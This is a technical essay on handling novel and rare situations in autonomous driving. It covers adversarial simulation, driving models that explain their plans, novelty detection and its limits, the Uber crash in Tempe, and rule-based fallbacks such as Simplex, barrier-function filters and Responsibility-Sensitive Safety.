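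*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes a framework that trains a car and an opposing vehicle against each other, with rewards shaped to favour near misses. An opponent rewarded simply for causing crashes could learn to ram the car, and the car would learn little from collisions that no action could prevent. The opponent becomes more aggressive as training goes on. The car improved significantly, though only in simulation. Liu, Ci and Xu (2026) report in *Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress in Adaptive Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving* that a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology also trains cars on deliberately generated high-risk encounters.

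The Michigan team generated its training situations in simulation too, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, which helped fund the work. Michigan Engineering reports that the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90 per cent in the tests at Mcity, the university's test track.

The announcement neither defines safety performance nor gives a baseline, and a picture caption gives the figure as "up to 90%". The comparison might be with the same car before the extra training, or with a car trained on crashes alone. Only the second comparison would show that near misses add anything. The starting crash rate matters too. If the car originally crashed a thousand times as often as human drivers, removing 90 per cent of its crashes would still leave it crashing a hundred times as often. Without those details, the figure is only a promising result from a test track.

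Liu calls the difficulty the seesaw problem. Engineers find a weakness and train the car on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same weakness turns up, or a completely new one. They can respond by designing a new network, which takes too much time and money, or by changing the training data. The title of the laboratory's 2024 code release, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"*, suggests the same difficulty.

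A likely reason for the seesaw is that a network uses the same parameters for many situations, so a correction for one changes its behaviour in others. For example, a car might have six crashes per million miles when other drivers cut in, and two when it brakes so hard that the driver behind runs into it. Training on cut-ins alone might reduce cut-in crashes to one, but also make the car brake for drivers who merely drift within their lane, which raises rear-end crashes to six. A test of cut-ins would show 83 per cent fewer crashes, although the total had fallen only from eight to seven.

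Near misses should help, because they include cases in which a mild reaction was enough. Faster testing also helps, since the developer has to retest everything after each correction. Neither protects against a new weakness in a situation that the tests do not cover.

### Events that no fleet has recorded

*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to generate large numbers of unseen states from existing driving logs. It moves the car off its recorded path, renders what the car's cameras would have recorded from there, and computes a sensible path for the policy to imitate. This provides examples of the recoveries that competent drivers rarely need to perform, so it addresses the problem of small errors compounding fairly directly.

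*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dangerous interactions with other road users. The system reconstructs scenes from real logs and generates high-stakes variations of them. A policy that already handles routine traffic then trains further on these variations, a stage called post-training. In an industrial simulator, the collision rate fell by 45.5 per cent. The researchers also drove about 200 kilometres on real roads without anyone having to take over.

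The road test is welcome, but 200 kilometres is too short to show much about rare events. A system that needed a person to take over every 67 kilometres on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing 200 without help. American drivers crash about twice per million miles, the rate given earlier, or once in roughly 800,000 kilometres. The evidence that *World Engine* makes emergencies safer therefore comes almost entirely from simulation.

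A learned world model relies less on any particular recording. It is a network trained to predict what the sensors will register next from what they register now and what the car does, and it can generate a whole drive by repeating the prediction. NVIDIA offers its Omniverse and Cosmos platforms for simulating worlds and generating synthetic data in this field. A developer could combine familiar elements, such as a lorry, a junction and fog, into a scene that no fleet has recorded. If the model has also learned from videos unrelated to driving, it may be able to add a fire to the scene.

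Such a fire may look right but behave wrongly. A model that has learned mainly from images has no direct measure of heat, so it may let the car pass 50 centimetres from the flames without consequences. It also uses its own output as the next input, so a small mistake can grow over a long prediction, much as a policy's errors do. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, cautions more generally that learned models of traffic capture correlations but fail on rare or unfamiliar events, and that simulations often omit essential details of the real world.

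A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator can also come to depend on the simulator's errors. If simulated drivers give way 95 per cent of the time when the car pulls out, the policy may learn to rely on this to save time. If real drivers give way only 80 per cent of the time, the manoeuvre goes wrong four times as often as it did in training. Engineers can find and correct this error by comparing the simulated drivers with recordings of real ones, but they have nothing to compare for an event that no car has recorded. The simulation is therefore hardest to check where they need it most. Evidence from other sources, such as fire-safety tests, would help, but only if somebody thinks to look for it.

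Somebody also has to decide what the car should do in the generated scene. The car learns caution from a simulated fire only if the reward penalises driving close to it or the example path keeps away from it. Simulation lets the car practise a situation before meeting it on the road, but only if a person or a program has already produced that situation or a similar one. There is a strong case for using simulation to make rare events common in training, because it does so at very little cost.

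### Driving models that put their reasons into words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, produces text about the scene and outputs a path or another driving action. It starts from a general model trained on large amounts of text and pictures. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) hopes that such models can give driving policies more "common-sense intuition". Kannan, a vice president at the driverless-car developer Motional, thinks this technique needs to be combined with the industry's work on rare cases.

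NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo platform for such models in January 2026. An article from the University of Leicester reports that Mercedes will use the technology in its new CLA models, which will not be fully autonomous at launch. In 2024, Waymo presented EMMA, a research model that writes the car's future positions as text. Its developers acknowledged that it could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

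The paper on Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model that plans more than six seconds ahead, compares it with a version that outputs a path without reasoning. On difficult recorded scenes, reasoning made the planned path up to 12 per cent more accurate. This is an open-loop measure, so the gain does not show that the car would drive better. When tested in a car on city streets, the model produced a plan in 99 milliseconds. This shows that a reasoning model can be fast enough for ordinary traffic, but it does not show that the reasoning prevents accidents.

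Waymo's WOD-E2E, published in 2025, is a benchmark for the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each very rare. Its roughly 4,000 recordings contain situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. Human raters scored several possible paths for each situation, and a model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is fairer than comparing the model's path only with the one that a single driver took. But this test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether the model would recover from its own mistakes. And because every situation was recorded, even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model handles something that no fleet has encountered.

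*VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to guide the training of a driving policy towards safer behaviour. The researchers tested the policy on a simulated four-lane road with more vehicles than it had trained with. Its driving score was 70.3 per cent higher than that of another learned method, FOSP, with 50 vehicles on the road, and 112.6 per cent higher with 150. Both methods got worse as traffic became denser, so the lead grew because the policy lost a smaller share of its score than FOSP did. If FOSP kept half its score between 50 and 150 vehicles, for example, the policy kept about 62 per cent. This is a modest gain in robustness to heavier traffic on the same road, which is not a novel situation.

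### Do the stated reasons produce the action?

A model could write "slowing down because of smoke ahead" and then plan a path at constant speed. Such a mismatch matters because a model that explains its plan seems easier to trust than one that outputs only a path. The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports that agreement between text and path rose by 37 per cent when it was rewarded during training. A rise from 62 to 85 per cent, for example, would be an increase of that size, and would still leave a mismatch in about one plan in seven.

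Even perfect agreement between the written reason and the path would not show that the reason produced the action. The model may brake because the car in front is braking, but output smoke as the reason because people usually mention smoke in such scenes. The text and path would agree, but the model might drive on when there is smoke and no car in front. An engineer can test for this by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the smoke from the image to see whether the car still brakes, or altering the written reason to see whether the path changes.

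Oh and Lee's experiment with hidden objects was a test of the first kind, and learning to explain accidents did not help their small models pass it. Larger models built for driving may well do better, but until someone tests them this way, a sensible explanation is only weak evidence that the model will behave sensibly next time.

### Slow reasoning beside a fast controller

Even a model that reasons well has to finish in time, and the slowest model that Huang and colleagues timed took about 4 seconds per plan. Many designers therefore pair a slow model with a fast one. Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes alongside a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both supply information to the part of the system that predicts other road users' behavior and produces paths.

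How much this helps depends on how early the hazard is visible. Suppose the fast part detects nothing wrong and the car keeps its speed until the slow model has finished. The slow model's computing time then adds to the reaction time in the earlier stopping-distance formula. If the slow model takes 4 seconds, the rest of the system takes 0.2 seconds and braking is the same as before, the car needs a clear view of about 72 metres at 50 km/h and 40 metres at 30 km/h. A burning vehicle on a straight road is usually visible from much further away, so even a model this slow could prevent the car from driving past it. For the pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, the model's answer would come more than three seconds too late.

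Developers can avoid the wait by using the slow model only in training. They could have it label thousands of scenes and train a fast policy on the answers. The fast policy learns the slow model's judgement of those scenes, but in a different kind of scene it has to extrapolate from those examples without the slow model's general knowledge.

The car could also slow down as soon as a scene looks strange, roughly as a careful driver does, and speed up again once the slow model has interpreted it. This would make the slow model useful at much shorter distances. The fast part of the system would have to detect, within a planning cycle or two, that the scene is unlike its training data.

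## Can a system tell in time that a situation is new?

A learned policy outputs a path whether or not its input resembles anything in the training data, so a car that should slow down in unfamiliar scenes needs a separate signal. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to provide this signal by checking during operation whether an input lies outside the training distribution. Fallbacks and handovers to a person also depend on such a signal to trigger them.

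Nearly all detectors reduce the current input to a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in how they compute the number.

### How detectors score an input

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A recognition network ends with one raw score $f_k$ for each class it can output, such as car or pedestrian. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one, and the detector takes the largest share:

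$$S_{conf} = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_c e^{f_c}}$$

A low value raises the alarm. The trouble is that only the differences between raw scores matter. In a network with two classes, raw scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3 per cent, and so do raw scores of 2 and −3, although the evidence for both classes is much weaker in the second case. The energy score, in its basic form

$$S_{energy} = \log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

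gives 10.0 for the first pair and 2.0 for the second, so a threshold can separate them. It still depends on unfamiliar objects producing low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Ensembles instead detect new situations by measuring how far the outputs of several networks differ. Developers train the networks on the same data from different random starting values. The functions $f$ and $g$ from the earlier extrapolation example, which agree on the training inputs, differ by 24 at an input of 5. The method works only if the networks extrapolate differently. If training favours smooth functions, the networks may all resemble $f$ and agree on driving past the burning vehicle. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) warns that such methods can stay overconfident when conditions change severely. Ensembles are also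 slow because the car has to run every network, which took more than 10 milliseconds per step in the paper's comparison.

Another approach uses a network's internal features to measure how far an input is from the training data. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues adapted one leading method, PixOOD, to run on car hardware (*Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, 2026). A general image network converts each 14-by-14-pixel patch of the picture into a list of numbers called features. Patches that look alike get similar lists. During training, which requires no examples of strange objects, the program condenses the features of ordinary street scenes into 1,000 typical examples for each of 19 classes. On the road, it measures how far each new patch is from the nearest typical example of a class and combines this distance with the network's raw score for that class. It flags the patch if the combination would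 be improbable for every class.

Detectors based on reconstruction error use a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. A large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. De Martino and colleagues note that these detectors tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that SelfOracle, a detector of this type, flagged only one or two of 15 challenge cases, depending on the version. This result is weak evidence about new scenes because the paper mainly studies mismatches between a driving model's written reasons and its path, which SelfOracle was not built to find.

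A car can also monitor how badly its predictions turn out. Guo and Su compare where a network expected other vehicles to go with where they went. A single large error may be chance, so their program groups the errors into blocks and keeps a running total:

$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

Here $D_k$ measures how much the errors in block $k$ differ from those on familiar data, and $\zeta$ is the difference expected in ordinary traffic. The total stays near zero while errors are normal and climbs when they remain abnormal. The calculation takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond per step, but the car must wait much longer to see where the other vehicles went. Guo and Su report a delay of about 17 steps, which is hard to reconcile with their blocks of 50 steps unless the program updates the total more often than the published algorithm does. Even 17 steps would take 1.7 seconds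 at ten steps a second, about twice the time available for the pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

### Choosing the threshold by conformal prediction

Someone still has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction is a procedure for choosing the threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate $\alpha$. The developer sets aside $n$ ordinary drives that played no part in training, records the highest score in each, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses as the threshold the one in position

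$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 drives and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is the 990th. If a new drive is of the same kind as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent. This holds however the scores are distributed, and however poor the detector is.

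*SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), two papers on robots controlled by learned policies, let the threshold vary during a task because scores naturally change over its course. Their bound covers the whole run rather than each moment.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new drive could have been any one of the calibration drives. A developer who calibrates in summer has no guarantee in the first snow. Losing the guarantee doesn't matter in a truly new situation, because the car should raise an alarm there anyway. But harmless changes, such as a different city or a dirty lens, can raise scores everywhere and cause far more false alarms than the developer allowed for.

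The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it, and would catch about 1 per cent of new situations. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that limits missed failures instead. In simulated flights, the share of failures it did not flag at least a quarter of a second ahead stayed below the chosen bound. But limiting misses this way requires examples of the failures in question, and none exist for a novel situation.

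### Three kinds of novelty

The methods have improved most at detecting unfamiliar objects, such as a cow on a railway track. The usual measure is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, which is the share of ordinary pixels a detector wrongly flags when researchers set its threshold to catch 95 per cent of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on a road benchmark called Fishyscapes. The table gives some of these rates in per cent.

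| Method | Objects inserted into street images | Real obstacles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (2017) | 23.31 | 10.36 |
| Distance in features (2018) | 11.70 | 11.24 |
| RPL (2023) | 0.85 | 2.52 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 0.27 | 0.06 |

On a different benchmark, *LARAD* (2026) reports similarly low rates of 0.07 per cent for obstacles and 2.51 per cent for a broader range of strange objects.

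These rates are per pixel, so they don't directly measure how often the system would raise an alarm. In an image with a million road pixels, 0.06 per cent is 600 pixels. The car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there if those pixels lie together, but software can ignore them if they are scattered specks.

The standard tests also count only pixels on the road and pavement. De Martino and colleagues found that PixOOD wrongly flagged 1.81 per cent of ordinary pixels under the standard rules, and 70.49 per cent when they counted the whole image. A car could limit its detector to the same area, but it would then get no warning of a tree about to fall across the road.

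Speed is less of a problem. The fastest version took 5.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 13.3 on a computer designed for vehicles, so it would fit easily into a planning cycle. However, those times are for images 640 pixels wide, while the road accuracy figures are for images 2,048 pixels wide. On railway images, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised the false-positive rate from 30 to 37 per cent.

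Traffic lights on the back of a lorry are an example of a semantic anomaly, which *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes as individually recognisable objects in an arrangement that is unusual for the context. A detector that checks one patch of an image at a time can easily miss this anomaly, because each patch looks like a traffic light.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running a vision-language model beside the driving software, once or twice a second, to catch these cases. They cut its computing time from about 25 seconds per image to half a second, partly by storing the network's parameters with only four bits each. But they tested accuracy with a different four-bit format, and on images of cracks and potholes rather than odd arrangements. In that format, the model found 47 per cent of the damaged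 roads, and 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. On video, it found only 10.6 per cent of the anomalies. The experiment shows that such an observer can be fast enough for hazards that develop over seconds, but it gives little reason to rely on one yet.

Runwal and colleagues also used a conventional image detector for comparison, and it separated clean from damaged roads almost perfectly. But the two sets of pictures came from different cameras in different places, so they conclude that the detector had probably learned to tell the data sets apart rather than to recognize damage.

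A situation can also be new because ordinary vehicles move in unusual ways. Guo and Su simulated this by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. When set to catch 95 per cent of the altered scenes, their detector also flagged 24 per cent of ordinary scenes on motorways and 39 per cent in dense city traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a delay of 8.2 steps before an alarm when it was known in advance what the change would look like, and 12.4 steps when it was not.

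The hardest cases are scenes that look familiar but call for a different response. A flat strip across the road is usually debris that a car may drive over, but at a fire it may be a hose full of water, and the car must stop. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge what the car does in a scene rather than how unusual the scene looks. A vision-language model takes the earlier part of a video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The system then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement.

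In 235 computer-generated clips, the system caught 85 of 110 inappropriate actions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 appropriate ones. A version in which people had marked the moment of decision caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the more dangerous mistake. That version also took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and most clips lasted 5 seconds. This is too slow to warn a moving car, though it could help developers review recordings after a drive.

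### When novelty detection can be learned at all

Some of these failures have a theoretical explanation. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when training on familiar data alone can produce a good detector. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector, whichever permitted kind of new data appears.

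A system generally cannot learn to detect new situations when they can produce the same input as familiar ones. Suppose a wet road and a flooded one sometimes give identical camera images. The detector makes the fewest mistakes by flagging these images if most of them show floods, and by letting them pass if most show wet roads. It cannot learn which is the case from training data that contains no floods.

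Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{out}(h)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are new, not a false-alarm rate. $R_{in}$ and $R_{out}$ are a detector's error rates on familiar and new inputs, $R_\alpha$ is its error rate on the mixture, and $\inf_h$ means the lowest value across the available detectors $h$. The two sides are equal only if one detector can do as well as possible on both kinds of input. Suppose the images don't reveal whether they show wet roads or floods. Passing them all gives no errors on wet roads, and flagging them all gives none on floods, so the right side is zero. But no detector can do both, and if a tenth of the images show floods, even the best detector is wrong a tenth of the time, so the left side is 0.1.

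Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors based on standard, fully connected networks or on the confidence and energy scores can learn detection in every case without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a one-megapixel colour image can take about $10^{7,200,000}$ different values, so no fleet will collect enough images for the result to be reassuring.

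Under suitable conditions, a system can learn to detect new inputs if they always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, and measuring the distance to the nearest familiar examples can be enough. This fits the experiments fairly well. A cow differs clearly from anything that usually lies on a railway track, while a full fire hose may look much like a flat strip of debris. Whether new and familiar situations overlap also depends on what the car measures, so a different sensor could help. One that gauges water depth could separate a flooded road from a wet one even when no camera can.

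Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This helps in principle, but developers who don't know which case they face cannot tell whether they have collected enough data.

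### One real alarm in 3,800

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if new situations are rare enough. Suppose a car's detector checks the scene ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of checks on ordinary scenes. That is 3.6 false alarms in an hour of 36,000 checks. Suppose a new situation occurs once in 1,000 hours and the detector catches it 95 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 hours, the car gets an average of 3,600 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 3,800 is real.

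For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 38 million checks. Guo and Su report a rate of 24 per cent for motorways, which would produce 8,640 false alarms an hour if it applied to every check. False alarms can outnumber real ones even when danger is fairly common. In *Drive the Thoughts*, a simple monitor based on a two-second following distance flagged 4 of 9 unsafe cases and 33 of 91 safe ones, so only about one alarm in nine was correct.

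Waiting for several alarms in a row may not rule out a false alarm, because consecutive images are almost identical and a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. If errors in successive checks were independent, three in a row would occur by chance once in a trillion checks. Waiting for three checks also takes at least 0.2 seconds from first to last, a quarter of the time available for the pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

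A better remedy is to make the first response mild. If each alarm makes the car slow briefly and delays its passengers by three seconds, the false alarms for each real one add up to a little over three hours of delay. That seems reasonable if it avoids a serious crash. If each alarm causes hard braking, the same detector endangers the drivers behind thousands of times for each situation it catches, and nobody should accept that. The threshold therefore depends on what the car does after an alarm and on whom a false alarm delays or endangers.

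### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

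The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
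| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

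A person walking a bicycle across a road is a familiar sight to human drivers, but this combination of familiar things fitted none of the software's categories, and the changing labels were a sign of that. An alarm based on those changes could have come in time. By the speeds in the NTSB's record, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. At the software's maximum braking rate of 7 m/s², it needed about 29 metres to stop, or 42 if the braking built up as gradually as the software's limits required. However, the NTSB's account does not show how often labels changed for harmless objects. If they changed constantly, the alarm would have had the base-rate problem described above.

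Uber had already faced that problem in another part of the software. When a situation called for emergency braking, the program first waited one second to check the hazard, look for another path or let the operator take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay, known as action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the delay began, it would still have hit her, but at about 28 km/h.

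When the second was over, with 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because its design ruled out full braking when that could no longer prevent a collision, even if it would make the impact less severe. The operator had received no warning when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

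Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may well be true, but Uber made the changes after studying this crash, so the claim is no evidence of how the software would handle the next object that fits none of its categories.

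The Volvo that Uber had modified also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Still, a braking system already on sale, with no one-second delay and no way of judging whether the situation was new, would probably have done much better than the experimental software.

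## What can rule-based fallbacks guarantee?

The Volvo's own braking system would probably have done better in Tempe because it needed only a distance, a speed and a fixed rule. Such a fallback works the same way whether or not the training data contained anything like the current scene. Engineers can sometimes prove that it will prevent a collision, whatever the learned policy outputs. But these proofs all rely on assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and other people's behaviour, which can also fail in a new situation.

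### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, normally drives but has no guarantees. A high-assurance controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, but may drive slowly or roughly. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to do something unsafe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school of thought relies on the simple controller and the switching logic to prove the system safe, so engineers can certify the system even if they can't certify the network inside it.

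The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. If the car is again travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its path, and the simple controller brakes fully at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, the car needs 16.6 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks, so the module must switch at any distance below 18 metres. At 18.5 metres the learned policy can safely keep control for one more cycle, but at the next check the car is 17.1 metres from the pedestrian and the simple controller must take over.

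A state is recoverable if the simple controller can still succeed from it. At this speed, a car 10 metres from the pedestrian is no longer in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit anyone. As long as the module switches in time, the guarantee does not depend on the policy. The network could output random steering and acceleration, within the limits the calculation allows for, and the car would still stop. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design, because engineers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

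In the original design, the simple controller kept control forever once it had taken over, so any intervention would end a car's trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the neural controller resume control afterwards and retrains it during operation so that it needs fewer interventions. The condition for handing back control has to be stricter than the one for taking it away, or a car near the boundary could switch between controllers several times a second.

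A controller simple enough to verify in advance may also drive poorly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In each cycle, their program calculates what would happen if the system carried out the proposed command and the backup controller then took over. If the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state that will remain safe, such as a standstill, the system carries out the command and the program stores the backup's plan. If not, the system follows the plan stored in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. Because the program checks each of the backup's plans, the backup can be a neural network too.

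A real car has many components, and a proof about one usually relies on assumptions about the others. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts, in which each component guarantees something provided that its assumptions hold. A planner might guarantee a safe gap if the recognition software reports every vehicle within 100 metres. Engineers can prove that the planner keeps the gap under that assumption, but nobody can prove that a recognition network will report everything it should, since it might miss people in yellow raincoats, for example.

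*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a learned system will encounter only what its developers anticipated. But in the paper's version of Simplex, the monitor enforces thresholds and safety constraints that come from that same testing and verification, so it will probably have no constraint for a hazard the developers never thought of.

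### Filters that correct each action

A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes and changes it only as far as necessary. One common method uses a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that measures the safety margin in state $x$. The margin is positive in recoverable states and zero at their edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x) \geq -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In plain terms, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. As the margin approaches zero, so does the permitted rate, and the margin therefore never becomes negative.

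For the car and the pedestrian, a suitable margin is the distance $D$ between them minus the braking distance:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ its maximum braking. Substituting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration the filter permits, $b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. The table shows the result at 50 km/h with $b = 7$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, assuming the brakes respond immediately.

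| Distance to the pedestrian | Margin | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 26.2 m | Acceleration up to 6.2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 11.2 m | Braking at 1.3 m/s² or harder |
| 18 m | 4.2 m | Braking at 4.9 m/s² or harder |
| 13.8 m | 0 | Full braking at 7 m/s² |

The filter intervenes gradually, whereas a Simplex switch does nothing and then brakes fully. At 25 metres, the filter would require no braking if $\alpha$ were 2, and 4.2 m/s² if $\alpha$ were 0.5. All three values prevent the collision in theory, but they differ in how long the pedestrian watches the car approach before it slows and in how sharply a driver behind has to react.

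In this example full braking always satisfies the inequality, so the filter always has an action to permit. That can change when engineers add a second margin. If a lorry is following closely, any braking hard enough to avoid the pedestrian may violate the margin to the lorry, leaving the filter with no action to permit. Engineers usually handle this by assigning a penalty to each margin violation and having the filter choose the action with the lowest total penalty. These penalties may look like technical settings, but they determine who bears the risk in a dilemma, as the weights in the Munich planner do.

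Another kind of filter computes reachable sets, which contain every position a vehicle could occupy within some short period, given its present state and a range of possible actions. The filter rejects an action if the car's set would overlap with another vehicle's. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the program computes these sets during operation for a one-tenth-scale model car. It treats the other vehicle's speed and direction as constant over that period.

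Assuming that other road users will keep their current speed and direction makes the calculation easy but the guarantee weak. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² is 4 metres behind its predicted position after one second. The safest alternative is to allow for every physically possible movement, but a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after two seconds. A car that had to avoid that whole circle could hardly drive down a street with people on the pavement. To drive at a useful speed, the car has to rely on people not making some of the movements they could.

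### A proof about following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote such expectations down as explicit rules. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

$$d = v_r p + \frac{a p^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a p)^2}{2 b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{max}}$$

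The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at $b_{max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $p$, and only then brakes at $b_{min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

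With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), $p = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 8$ m/s², the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25. The required gap is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at that speed.

The proof proceeds from one moment to the next. If the gap is at least $d$, the rear car can stop in time even in the bad case. If the gap falls to $d$, the rules require the rear car to respond within $p$ and then brake at $b_{min}$ or harder until the gap is sufficient again. A car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule therefore never runs into the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this proof checked by a computer program, the theorem prover KeYmaera X. This version covers movement along the lane but not sideways. The researchers also turned the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves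 the proof, and used the code to test simulated cars.

A machine-checked proof rules out errors in the reasoning, which is valuable because people easily overlook a case when reasoning about two moving cars. But it cannot show that $b_{max}$ is 8 m/s² on a given road, and the table shows how much the required gap depends on such values.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
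| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
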